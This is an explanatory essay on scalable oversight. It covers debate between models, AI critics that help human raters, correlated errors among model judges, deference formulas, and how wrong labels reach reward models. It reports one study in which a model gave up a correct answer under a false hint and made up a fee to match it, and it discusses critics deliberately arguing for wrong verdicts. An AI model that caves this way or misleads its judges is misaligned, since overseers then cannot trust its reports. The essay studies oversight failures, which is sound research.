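In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, separated the effect of a first critique from the effect of the argument that follows it. All their judges were models, so the results are only indirect evidence about human raters. A strong model answered 976 programming-contest problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The judge saw one of the following:

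- the answer alone
- the answer and its author's arguments for it
- the answer and a critic's opening verdict, with reasons
- a full debate, in which the author and the critic also made two rounds of speeches

The critic was the same model as the author, in a separate role. The critic could agree with the answer, so no model had to argue for a side it had judged wrong.

Debate raised the judges' scores by 14 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five model pairings, compared with giving them only the author's arguments. The score is the average of a judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as both author and critic, for example, the judge wrongly approved 18.3% of all answers when given only the author's arguments and 8.3% after a debate.

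Nearly all of this gain came from the critic's opening speech. In the three pairings that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of answers. Those speeches included the author's replies to the critic, so a defender added almost nothing for these judges. Adding a second advocate, so that two models each wrote and defended their own answer, didn't help either. The judge's score did not reliably change in one programming pairing and fell by 5.6 points in another.

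In one programming problem, a critique helped the judge catch an error. The code had to decide whether a tree with n nodes could have a given total. Given only the answer, the judge repeated the problem's own examples and approved it. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the code accepted totals from n upward. The judge then worked through a small tree that neither model had tried, found that the code failed on it, and rejected the answer.

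### When the judge stops checking

In the two pairings that did not benefit, the judges tended to summarize the critic's position instead of checking it. The drop in checking was clearest in the gpt-oss pairing, where the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In a pairing of two small Qwen models, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. In the three pairings that benefited, it stayed between 78% and 100% with and without a critic. A model classified the judges' behavior and no person checked its work, but small measurement errors could not explain a drop as large as the one in the gpt-oss pairing.

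A judge that has stopped checking can also ignore a correct critique. In one gpt-oss debate, the critic noticed that a program gave the wrong result when its input was 0. The judge incorrectly replied that the program had a special case for 0 and approved the wrong answer with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it classifies answers more accurately than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition held in either of the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The rule is also still a hypothesis that needs more testing, because it is based on only five pairings.

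A better judge could replace much of the critic's contribution. On the larger Qwen pairing, adding the critic's opening raised the judge's score from 66 to 85. A larger judge model scored 80 without a critic and 85 with one. Simplifying the original judge's instructions halved the gain from full debate, to 7.3 points. For human raters, the equivalent would be more time, more training or better tools, and a developer should compare the cost of these with the cost of another critic.

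### What the critics missed

Elasky and colleagues call the critic's verdict "positive" when it agrees with the answer, so their "false positive" is a missed flaw and their "false negative" is a false alarm. In the table, the first percentage is the share of all answers. The percentage in brackets, calculated from the same results, is the share of flawed answers that the critic endorsed (for missed flaws) or the share of sound answers that it objected to (for false alarms).

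| Author and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Missed flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 8.3% (22%) | 0.8% (1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 20.2% (51%) | 1.7% (3%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 7.2% (27%) | 3.5% (5%) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | None detected | 17.3% (53%) | 3.0% (4%) |
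| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | None detected | 13.0% (37%) | 10.7% (16%) |

The critics missed flaws more often than they invented them. When the Opus critic objected to an answer, it was right 92% of the time, but about a quarter of the answers it endorsed were wrong. In most cases where the critic missed a flaw, it accepted the answer's assumptions and checked only whether the rest followed from them.

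False alarms were more common on code than on puzzles. A critic can write a plausible but wrong account of what a program does, and a judge that doesn't run the program may believe it. A false rule for a puzzle is easier to expose because the judge can check it against several worked examples.

In the pairings that benefited, the critic removed many of the judge's errors and left the judge's score within 3 points of the critic's own. Judges in full debates wrongly approved 8.3%, 18.5% and 8.7% of all answers, close to the 8.3%, 20.2% and 7.2% that the critics had endorsed by mistake.

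### Debates with human judges

People have gained more consistently from hearing both sides than from hearing one, although the way the two are compared usually favors debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged whether claims about the disease were true. Some sessions were debates between two GPT-4o models arguing opposite sides, and the rest were consultancies with a single GPT-4o adviser.

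Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after advice from a single adviser. Among people who started with a correct verdict, 12% to 20% were wrong after a debate, depending on how confident they had been, compared with 27% to 41% after hearing one adviser. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was clear for people with mainstream views, but could have been due to chance for the skeptics.

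In the published breakdown, people with one adviser were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right, and 37% when it was wrong. At those rates, people whose adviser was right more than about 70% of the time might do better than the 70.1% reached with debate. So if a developer's critic is right 90% of the time, adding an opposing voice can't be expected to improve every label. Displays that showed evidence for both sides had the same trade-off.

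In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had the newer Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve after they consulted a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Even 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Weaker model judges had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

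Kenton and colleagues also found mixed results using models as judges on nine tasks. Debate always beat assigned-side consultancy. Compared with a judge working alone, it helped mainly when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, as in the story experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. When the judge had all the information, debate helped little or not at all, and it lowered accuracy when the judge was as strong as the debaters.

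When one side could choose the answer it argued for, debate made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Kenton and colleagues also found that one round of argument worked as well as three. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues found that later speeches had only a small effect. Neither experiment tested whether a reply helps a person who has just read a false alarm.

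### A defender that gives in

The policy is a natural choice of defender because it can explain why it wrote the answer as it did, but it may also abandon a sound answer under criticism. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), a second model without access to the correct answers criticized the reasoning of five models that are now old. On questions about cause and effect, those five models abandoned 21% to 32% of their correct answers after forceful criticism. They did so far less often in mathematics.

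In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that some fees exceeded a budget by $9,500. The auditing model mentioned a false hint of $11,403 and asked whether the calculation had left out a setup fee. Claude then invented a fee to reach $11,403. A rater who saw only this reply would think the critic had found a real error.

To address this, developers can keep the original answer fixed and have the defender mark each claim in the critique as accepted or disputed, with evidence for each choice. The rater can then check the defender's concessions like any other claim. Developers shouldn't order the defender never to concede, because it would then defend flawed answers too. If the policy's reward depends on the label, training could also teach the policy to write persuasive defenses of bad answers, so a separate model may be a safer defender.

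Even a defender that stands firm may not persuade the critic. In one puzzle debate, the critic misread a 6 in the answer as a 7 and called it an illegal color. The defender quoted the row correctly, but the critic repeated its mistake. The exchange was still useful because it reduced the dispute to one number that a judge could look up.

### Checking the critique instead of the answer

A critic of the critique does less than a defender, because it only has to judge whether the complaints are correct. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) offers a way to score a critique by dividing it into single claims. Precision is the share of those claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the points the critique should have made that it did make. If a critique makes three claims, two of them correct, and the answer has four real flaws, its precision is 67% and its recall is 50%. Removing the false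 claim would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 50%, because the critique would still miss two flaws.

Some evidence suggests that checking becomes easier at each step. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), annotators were 66% accurate when they answered mathematics questions from a Chinese university entrance exam, 83% when they critiqued answers and 91% when they critiqued critiques. But each later stage builds on the work of the earlier ones. When the researchers roughly equalized effort by taking a majority vote among several people at the earlier stages, the figures were 82%, 87% and 91%. The remaining improvement is encouraging, but mathematics has definite answers, and the same gains may not appear for critiques of tone or medical advice.

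A checker that reviews the critic's flags also makes mistakes. The example critic raises 80 true flags and 135 false ones on 1,000 answers. If a checker removes 70% of the false flags and wrongly removes 15% of the true ones, about 68 true flags and 41 false ones remain. The share of flags that are right rises from 37% to 63%, but raters no longer see the flags for 12 real flaws. A developer therefore has to test the checker too, on both true and false critiques.

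### Critics that share their mistakes

Agreement between critics is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even across companies.

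Critics may become less independent as models grow more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that their mistakes became more alike as capability rose, after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A critic may therefore be lenient toward a policy with similar blind spots, and a second critic from the same family may miss the same errors.

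We can express the loss of independence as a number of *effective votes*. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of c, their agreement carries about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges from seven families, or about 2.2 effective votes. The judges decided whether one statement followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

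Other panels gave similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten model judges are worth about 3.5 votes, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate their shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. That panel still beat each of its members, whereas Kohli's was no better than its best judge.

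These correlations limit how much a developer gains by requiring two critics to agree. Suppose each critic flags 10% of sound answers and 80% of flawed ones. If each critic has error rate e and their errors have correlation c, the chance that both err on the same answer is e² + c × e × (1 − e). The table uses the SynthAVE correlations and assumes that 10% of answers are flawed.

| Rule for showing a flag | Sound answers flagged | Flawed answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
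|---|---|---|---|
| One critic flags the answer | 10% | 80% | 47% |
| Two critics from one family agree | 5.8% | 72% | 58% |
| Two critics from different families agree | 4.1% | 69% | 66% |
| Two critics with unrelated errors agree | 1% | 64% | 88% |

Choosing critics from different model families helps, but the critics are still far from independent. Requiring both to name the same flaw would remove more false alarms than requiring only the same verdict, because two critics can reject a sound answer for different invented reasons. It would also hide some real flaws that only one critic found.

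Critics should give their verdicts before they see each other's work. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than a wrong minority adopted the right one. The pattern reversed in more varied panels. Agreement reached through discussion can therefore be weaker evidence than matching verdicts given separately.

### Arguments too long to check

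When a critique reaches its conclusion in many steps, a flaw can be hard for both the rater and a second critic to find. If 20 steps each have an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 67%. Each step looks plausible on its own, and if exactly one is wrong, a rater who checks three at random has a 15% chance of finding it. An honest second critic may suspect that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which step fails.

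Elasky and colleagues mention prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025 to reduce this problem. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true, so it can express doubt without locating the exact error. The proposal is theoretical, and Elasky and colleagues did not test it. In ordinary rating work, a developer can avoid many such arguments by asking for short critiques that end in one decisive check, such as an input that should make the program fail.

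### When a second voice is worth its cost

Before adding another model, a developer should run two experiments on answers with known labels. The first compares the critic's accuracy with that of unassisted raters, since a critic that is no more accurate won't help them much. The second measures whether raters still open sources and run tests after seeing the critique. If they stop, another argument could make the problem worse, so the developer should enforce the claim-by-claim check first.

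Longer exchanges can cost much more than a single critique. In the Opus pairing, judging an existing answer cost about $0.43 per puzzle, or $0.76 with one critique. A full debate cost $1.55 and didn't give reliably better verdicts. With human raters, reading time usually matters more than these fees. Sessions in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes each.

Bringing in a defender only when the critic objects therefore takes less of the raters' time. Suppose a reply takes two minutes to read and lowers the share of false flags that raters believe from 40% to 20%, but also lowers the share of true flags they believe from 90% to 85%. For the critic with 80 true flags and 135 false ones, the replies would prevent 27 wrong labels and cause four, a net gain of 23 correct labels. Reading the replies would take about seven hours, or 19 minutes for each correct label gained.

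The result changes if half the answers are flawed. The same critic would then raise 400 true flags and 75 false ones, and the defender's replies would prevent 15 wrong labels but cause 20. These effects on raters are invented. A defender is most useful when the policy is good and most objections are false. When flaws are common, a second critic that looks for missed problems is likely to help more.

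If one critic and one independent check disagree about an important claim, adding more models is unlikely to settle it. In Kohli's panel, going from five judges to nine added only about 0.2 effective votes. Evidence that does not depend on the models' shared blind spots can come from running the code, checking the full source document, or asking an expert who has not seen the models' verdicts.

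## Comparing the assisted rater with the rater alone and the critic alone

Before adopting a critic, a developer needs to know whether assisted labels are better than both the rater's unassisted labels and the critic's own verdicts. If every verdict is either right or wrong, the developer can predict the result from three numbers: the rater's unassisted accuracy (u), the critic's accuracy (c), and the deference rate (d), the share of disagreements in which the rater adopts the critic's verdict.

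### A formula for assisted accuracy

When the rater and the critic are both right or both wrong, they agree, and the rater has nothing to change. Deference matters only when they disagree. Let G be the share of items on which the rater is wrong and the critic right, and L the share on which the rater is right and the critic wrong. The rater corrects d × G of the items and spoils d × L, so assisted accuracy is u + d(G − L). The items that both get right count equally toward u and c, so G − L is the same as c − u. This gives:

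assisted accuracy = u + d(c − u)

The formula rests on these assumptions:

- every critique implies a verdict
- a critique never changes a verdict that it agrees with
- raters take as much care over their first verdicts as they would without a critic
- raters defer equally often to right and wrong critiques

Suppose the rater is right on 75% of items, the critic on 88%, and the deference rate is 80%. Assisted accuracy is then 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.13 = 85.4%. If the rater and the critic also err independently, the remaining errors break down as follows.

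| Rater's first verdict | Critic's verdict | Items per 100 | Errors left per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 66 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 9 | 7.2 that the rater would not have made alone |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 4.4 that the rater kept despite a correct critique |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 3.0 that both made |

The critic removes 17.6 of the rater's original 25 errors and adds 7.2 new ones, leaving 14.6. The remaining errors are more concentrated on items the critic would get wrong, which account for 10.2 of the 14.6 errors with the critic, compared with 3 of the 25 without it.

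The total is 14.6 errors whether or not the rater's and critic's errors are independent, but the breakdown changes. If the critic erred only on items that the rater also got wrong, there would be 12 shared errors, 2.6 kept errors and no new errors. If the two never erred on the same item, there would be 9.6 new errors and 5 kept errors. An auditor who knows only the three accuracies can't tell these cases apart, which is another reason to record first verdicts.

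### When the critic fails on one kind of item

Suppose the critic is right only 10% of the time on one class of items, such as answers in an unusual programming style. If raters defer as often as before, their accuracy on this class falls from 75% to 0.75 + 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.75) = 23%. The table shows the case where this class makes up 5% of all items and the critic's overall accuracy is still 88%.

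| Items | Share of all items | Rater alone | Critic alone | Rater with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 75% | 92.1% | 88.7% |
| Critic's weak class | 5% | 75% | 10% | 23% |
| All | 100% | 75% | 88% | 85.4% |

The bottom row is the same as in the first example, so the average doesn't reveal the problem. The weak class accounts for 5% of the raters' errors without a critic and 26% with one. Errors become less common overall but concentrate where the critic is weak, which means the point of failure has moved from the rater to the critic.

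Raters might defer less on this class if its critiques looked odd to them. The formula can't predict this, so the auditor has to measure deference separately for each class.

### Why the critic alone is a necessary baseline

Raters who do better with the critic than alone may still be unable to tell good critiques from bad ones. When the critic is more accurate than the rater, any amount of deference helps, even if the rater settles each disagreement by tossing a coin. In the example, tossing a coin would give 81.5% accuracy.

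The critic alone would score 88%, 2.6 points higher than the assisted rater, because out of every 100 items the rater correctly overrules the critic on 1.8 and wrongly overrules it on 4.4. If the developer looked only at the rise from 75% for the rater alone to 85.4% for the assisted rater, it would miss that the rater's involvement lowers the critic's accuracy.

If the rater defers equally often to right and wrong critiques, assisted accuracy always falls between the rater's accuracy alone and the critic's. The assisted rater can do better than both only by deferring more often to right critiques than to wrong ones. If the rater defers to right critiques at rate dR and to wrong ones at rate dW, assisted accuracy is u + dR × G − dW × L. This exceeds the critic's accuracy when (1 − dW) / (1 − dR) is greater than G / L.

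In the example, G / L is 22 / 9, or about 2.4, so to match the critic alone, raters who disagree with it must keep their own verdict at least 2.4 times as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Raters who defer to the critic 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong meet this requirement, because they keep their own verdict 10% and 40% of the time. Their accuracy is 89.4%. The requirement gets harder to meet as critics improve. With a critic that is right 97% of the time, the ratio is about 10.8, so raters who keep their own verdict in 5% of disagreements when the critic is right would have to do so in 54% when it is wrong.

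A rater can therefore be quite good at judging critiques and still produce less accurate labels than the critic would alone. The rater in the earlier example log would have been right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the critic.

Majority voting doesn't solve this when raters share a critic, as the earlier example of nine raters showed. At a deference rate of 80%, a panel of nine would almost always repeat the critic's verdict and score 88%, compared with about 95% without a critic.

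Developers may still have good reasons to keep raters despite these results. A critic's accuracy on test items is weak evidence of its accuracy on work that has no answer key, and without raters nobody would notice if the critic began to mislead. Raters may also be worth their cost if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if they lower average accuracy. But a developer who keeps raters for these reasons should measure how many such errors they catch.

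### What 106 experiments found

Teams of people and AI have often done worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments provided 370 comparisons. The review reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

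On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54), but did better than people alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46).

The formula predicts the first pattern, because people who defer to a better AI only some of the time do better than they would alone but worse than the AI. A single deference rate can't explain the second pattern. In those experiments, people must have been selective about when to follow the AI, or the teams must have reached correct answers that neither the person nor the AI would have given alone.

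Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which fits a deference rate of 14 / 18 = 78%. On bird photographs they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. No single deference rate can produce that result, because 90% is higher than either the people or the AI scored alone. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, they must have accepted at least 65% of its corrections. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust an AI. Some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on each type of item, which may have helped.

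Rating with an AI critic resembles the experiments in which human-AI teams did poorly. Teams showed losses on decision tasks (−0.27), and in more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. However, results varied widely, and the losses were concentrated in studies from 2020 and 2021, while the averages for 2022 and 2023 were close to zero. The review also found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the estimated gain of 0.64 in that comparison may be too high.

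All of these experiments predate current critics. Teams lost the most on tasks where the AI alone outperformed the human alone, and there should be more rating tasks like that as critics improve.

### Did people check the model or defer to it?

An early test of scalable oversight seemed more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered four-option questions with help from an Anthropic chatbot that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The other came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of long stories, and for this set people had only five minutes per question. Four people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model and 100 without it.

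| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People with the model beat both baselines on both tasks. On MMLU, people and the model were equally accurate alone, so a single deference rate would predict no gain, yet accuracy rose by 18 points. The AI-only baseline depends on how the researchers use the model. When they sampled 20 attempts at reasoning and kept the one that a preference model scored highest, the lead of assisted people over the model alone on MMLU shrank from 18 points to 10.

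Unlike typical raters, the participants were told the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best performer on each task, who had scored 84% and 89% alone, because they wanted to study people who needed help. The results therefore don't show how the model would affect the strongest raters.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations in 2025 and found that, on MMLU, people sent an average of 5.6 messages before a wrong answer and 4.5 before a correct one, even though participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped them. The gap was larger in a replication, with averages of 5.8 and 3.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have used a simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which could explain some of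 the gain.

A rough calculation shows how much people could gain by deferring to the model only when they don't know the answer. Suppose that people working alone know some of the answers and guess among the four options on the rest. To score 57.2%, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they defer to the model on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, their accuracy is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The actual figure was 75.4%. The close match may be a coincidence, because real people also have partial knowledge, but the calculation shows that people could have made the whole gain without evaluating any of the model's arguments.

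In a log of verdicts, people using this strategy would look skilled at judging the model, even though they would accept everything it told them on questions they didn't know. When they disagreed with it, they would adopt all of its correct answers but only about 25% of its wrong ones, because they already knew most of the answers they had right.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people worked this way. Hard questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. On QuALITY, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy, and the same calculation predicts only 72%, while people achieved 76.8%. Participants there asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story, so checking probably did help.

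A strategy based on the rater's own knowledge stops helping once the critic's knowledge includes everything the rater knows. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which used questions that most participants couldn't answer, people with the model did worse than the model alone. An auditor can check for the same problem by looking only at items where raters had low confidence in their first verdicts. If assisted raters are no more accurate than the critic on those items, their checking adds no accuracy where it is most needed.

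### Measuring whether a set-up rewards the truth

Another weakness of accuracy as a measure of oversight is that it depends on how often the AI is honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a set-up called OpenTrust, in which a judge believes whatever the AI says. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which side to argue on a sample of math problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would score above 90% without providing any oversight.

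They propose a different measure, the *agent score difference*. The experimenter runs each question twice, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once for the false one. The score is ln(pT) − ln(pF), where pT is the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run and pF is the probability that the judge gives the false answer in the second. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge fully believes both.

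This measure gives a much less favorable result than accuracy does for the example at the start of this section. The assisted rater agrees with the critic 95% of the time when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, which gives a score of ln(0.95 / 0.85) = 0.11. Raters who never saw the critique would agree with a true verdict 75% of the time and a false one 25%, for a score of 1.10. So showing the critique raises accuracy by about 10 points but removes nine-tenths of the advantage that a truthful critic has over a lying one. If a developer trained the critic on assisted raters' agreement, the training would reward honesty only slightly more than lying.

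Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents. On their version of the score, which had a maximum of 2, debates scored about 1.4 and the judge alone scored 1.24. Having the judge read a single argument scored 1.23, but consultancy, in which a model could also question the agent, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. The prompts differed between these last two set-ups, so the questioning may not be the only cause of the lower score. The experiment had no human judges, so its ranking may not apply to human raters.

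The measure relies on models lying as well when instructed to as they would when really trying to deceive. It also averages over questions, so, like accuracy, it can hide poor performance on one class of questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at the worst scores, because a single dangerous failure may matter more than the average.

### The comparisons an auditor should ask for

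A full comparison needs other arms besides raters with the critic and raters without it. Each arm in this table should use the same items, and the auditor should assign raters to the arms at random.

| Arm | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Raters alone, with as much time as assisted raters get | Whether the critic helps more than extra time would |
| Critic alone, with its best prompt and several attempts | Whether raters improve on the critic |
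| Raters with the critic, after recording a first verdict | How often raters defer to right and wrong critiques |
| Raters with a critic instructed to argue for the wrong verdict | How much protection raters give against deception |
| Raters and critic working separately, with a fixed rule to combine their verdicts | Whether raters need to see the critique at all |

Good results support the last arm, which auditors could easily overlook. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, described in the 2024 review, an AI classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and sent the rest to people. This reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Jain and colleagues also improved on their AI's accuracy by sending people the cases where its confidence was lowest. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate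 medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI models did better than either alone because the two made different errors. Showing raters a critique can reduce this benefit by making their errors more like the critic's.

The auditor should then break down every arm's results the same way the critic's test report does, and also by how easily raters can check the critic's claims. A random sample is often too small for this. If a weak class makes up 5% of the work, a random sample of 200 items will contain only about ten from it. Deliberately choosing 20 items from that class would usually be enough to tell an accuracy of 23% from one of 75%.

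An auditor who doesn't know in advance which classes are weak can collect the items the critic got wrong when working alone, group them by cause and look for more items like them. With many groups, a few will look bad by chance, so the auditor should retest any suspicious group on new items.

Finding the weak class can be worth more than improving the average. Given the accuracies in the earlier table, a developer could use the critic's verdicts for ordinary items and send the weak class to raters who don't see a critique. Overall accuracy would then be about 91%, higher than any of the three methods achieves on all items.

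## Following wrong critiques into preference labels and the trained model

The formula for assisted accuracy predicts how many labels will be wrong, but not what a model will learn from them, which depends on whether the wrong labels have something in common.

### How a small error removes a sound style

Suppose a critic flags list multiplication in Python even when it is harmless, as when it creates a row of zeros. Raters compare each of the policy's answers with a worse answer from an older model. Without the critic, they prefer the policy's answer 90% of the time. In 5% of comparisons, the policy's answer is correct but contains a harmless list multiplication. The critic wrongly flags 60% of these answers, and raters who see a false flag accept it and choose the older model's answer 70% of the time.

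The critic therefore decides the label in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of these comparisons. Raters judge the other 58% as they would have alone, so the share of labels favoring the style falls to 0.9 × 0.58 = 52.2%.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of p gives a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for 90% and 0.09 for 52.2%. The reward model therefore scores sound answers in this style barely higher than the older model's worse ones. The table compares this result with the result when the same number of wrong labels is spread evenly over all comparisons.

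| | No critic | Errors all on one style | Same errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall label accuracy | 90% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Preference for answers in the style | 90% | 52.2% | 88.1% |
| Reward gap for answers in the style | 2.20 | 0.09 | 2.00 |
| Reward gap for the policy's other answers | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| Share of answers in the style after training | 5% | 0.6% | 5% |

The last row assumes a common training objective, which maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a penalty weight of 1, the optimal policy gives each answer its original probability times e raised to its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Evenly spread errors lower the reward of every kind of answer equally, so the style keeps its 5% share. Concentrated errors put the style's reward 2.11 below that of equally good answers, and the policy almost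 stops using the style. Overall label accuracy falls by 1.9 points in both cases.

If raters yielded more than 74% of the time, the gap would become negative and the reward model would score the older model's worse answers higher. If the reward model couldn't recognize the style, the damage would instead affect all answers, each only slightly.

Reward models may also exaggerate such patterns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's on pairs of answers designed to isolate one superficial feature at a time. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A slight but consistent bias in the labels could therefore become larger in the reward model than the formula predicts.

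### Labels that drift toward the assistant

The example assumes that raters often defer to the critique. Two studies of people labeling text show how far their labels can move toward a model's suggestions, although the models suggested labels rather than critiques.

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to mark the themes in quotations from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labeled each of 200 quotations from New York, and a theme became a majority label if at least three chose it. The majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's suggestions by 81% to 87% when annotators saw the suggestions, compared with 40% when they worked without them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent this increase.

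The drift also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 score was 0.47 out of 1 against the unassisted labels, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. On one theme, health education and support, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. A developer who tests a critic on labels it helped produce will overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

Checking the labels against a second model might not reveal the problem, because GPT-4's labels matched Llama 3.1's more closely (0.62) than they matched the unassisted human labels. Asking annotators how confident they were might not reveal it either, since those who saw suggestions generally reported more confidence in their answers. The themes were open to interpretation, so the experiment shows that the suggestions changed the labels but not that they made them less accurate.

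Experts' labels also moved toward a model's when they saw its suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews, with GPT-4's suggestions for one document and without them for another. Their chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4 was 43.9% without the suggestions and 71.5% with them.

In an earlier stage, the experts drew up the list of topics. Two worked without the model's list and agreed on 27 topics, while two who saw it settled on 12, mostly by merging or deleting its suggestions. The model's list left out five topics that the whole group later included, such as policing and surveillance. An assistant's omissions can therefore shape the labels as much as its suggestions do. But with only four experts, differences between people may explain part of the gap between the two pairs' lists.

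### How much random error training can absorb

Most of the direct evidence on how bad labels affect a trained model comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method a *verifier*, often a program, accepts or rejects each answer, and training rewards the accepted ones. A verifier that rejects a correct answer is much like a rater who believes a critic's false alarm, and one that accepts a wrong answer is much like a rater who misses a flaw.

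If a verifier makes mistakes at random, correct answers can still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. If it accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a correct answer receives 0.5 more reward on average, compared with 1 more under a perfect verifier. The signal is half as strong but still favors correct answers. According to a later summary of its theory, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that perfect learning remains possible as long as this difference is positive, and that training collapses if it is negative.

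The amount of error that models tolerate varies across experiments. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) got good results when 60% of the answers in the key were random wrong ones. With 90% wrong, the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models tolerated up to 70% corrupted labels in mathematics and science but got worse on graph problems at 50%, as did Llama models.

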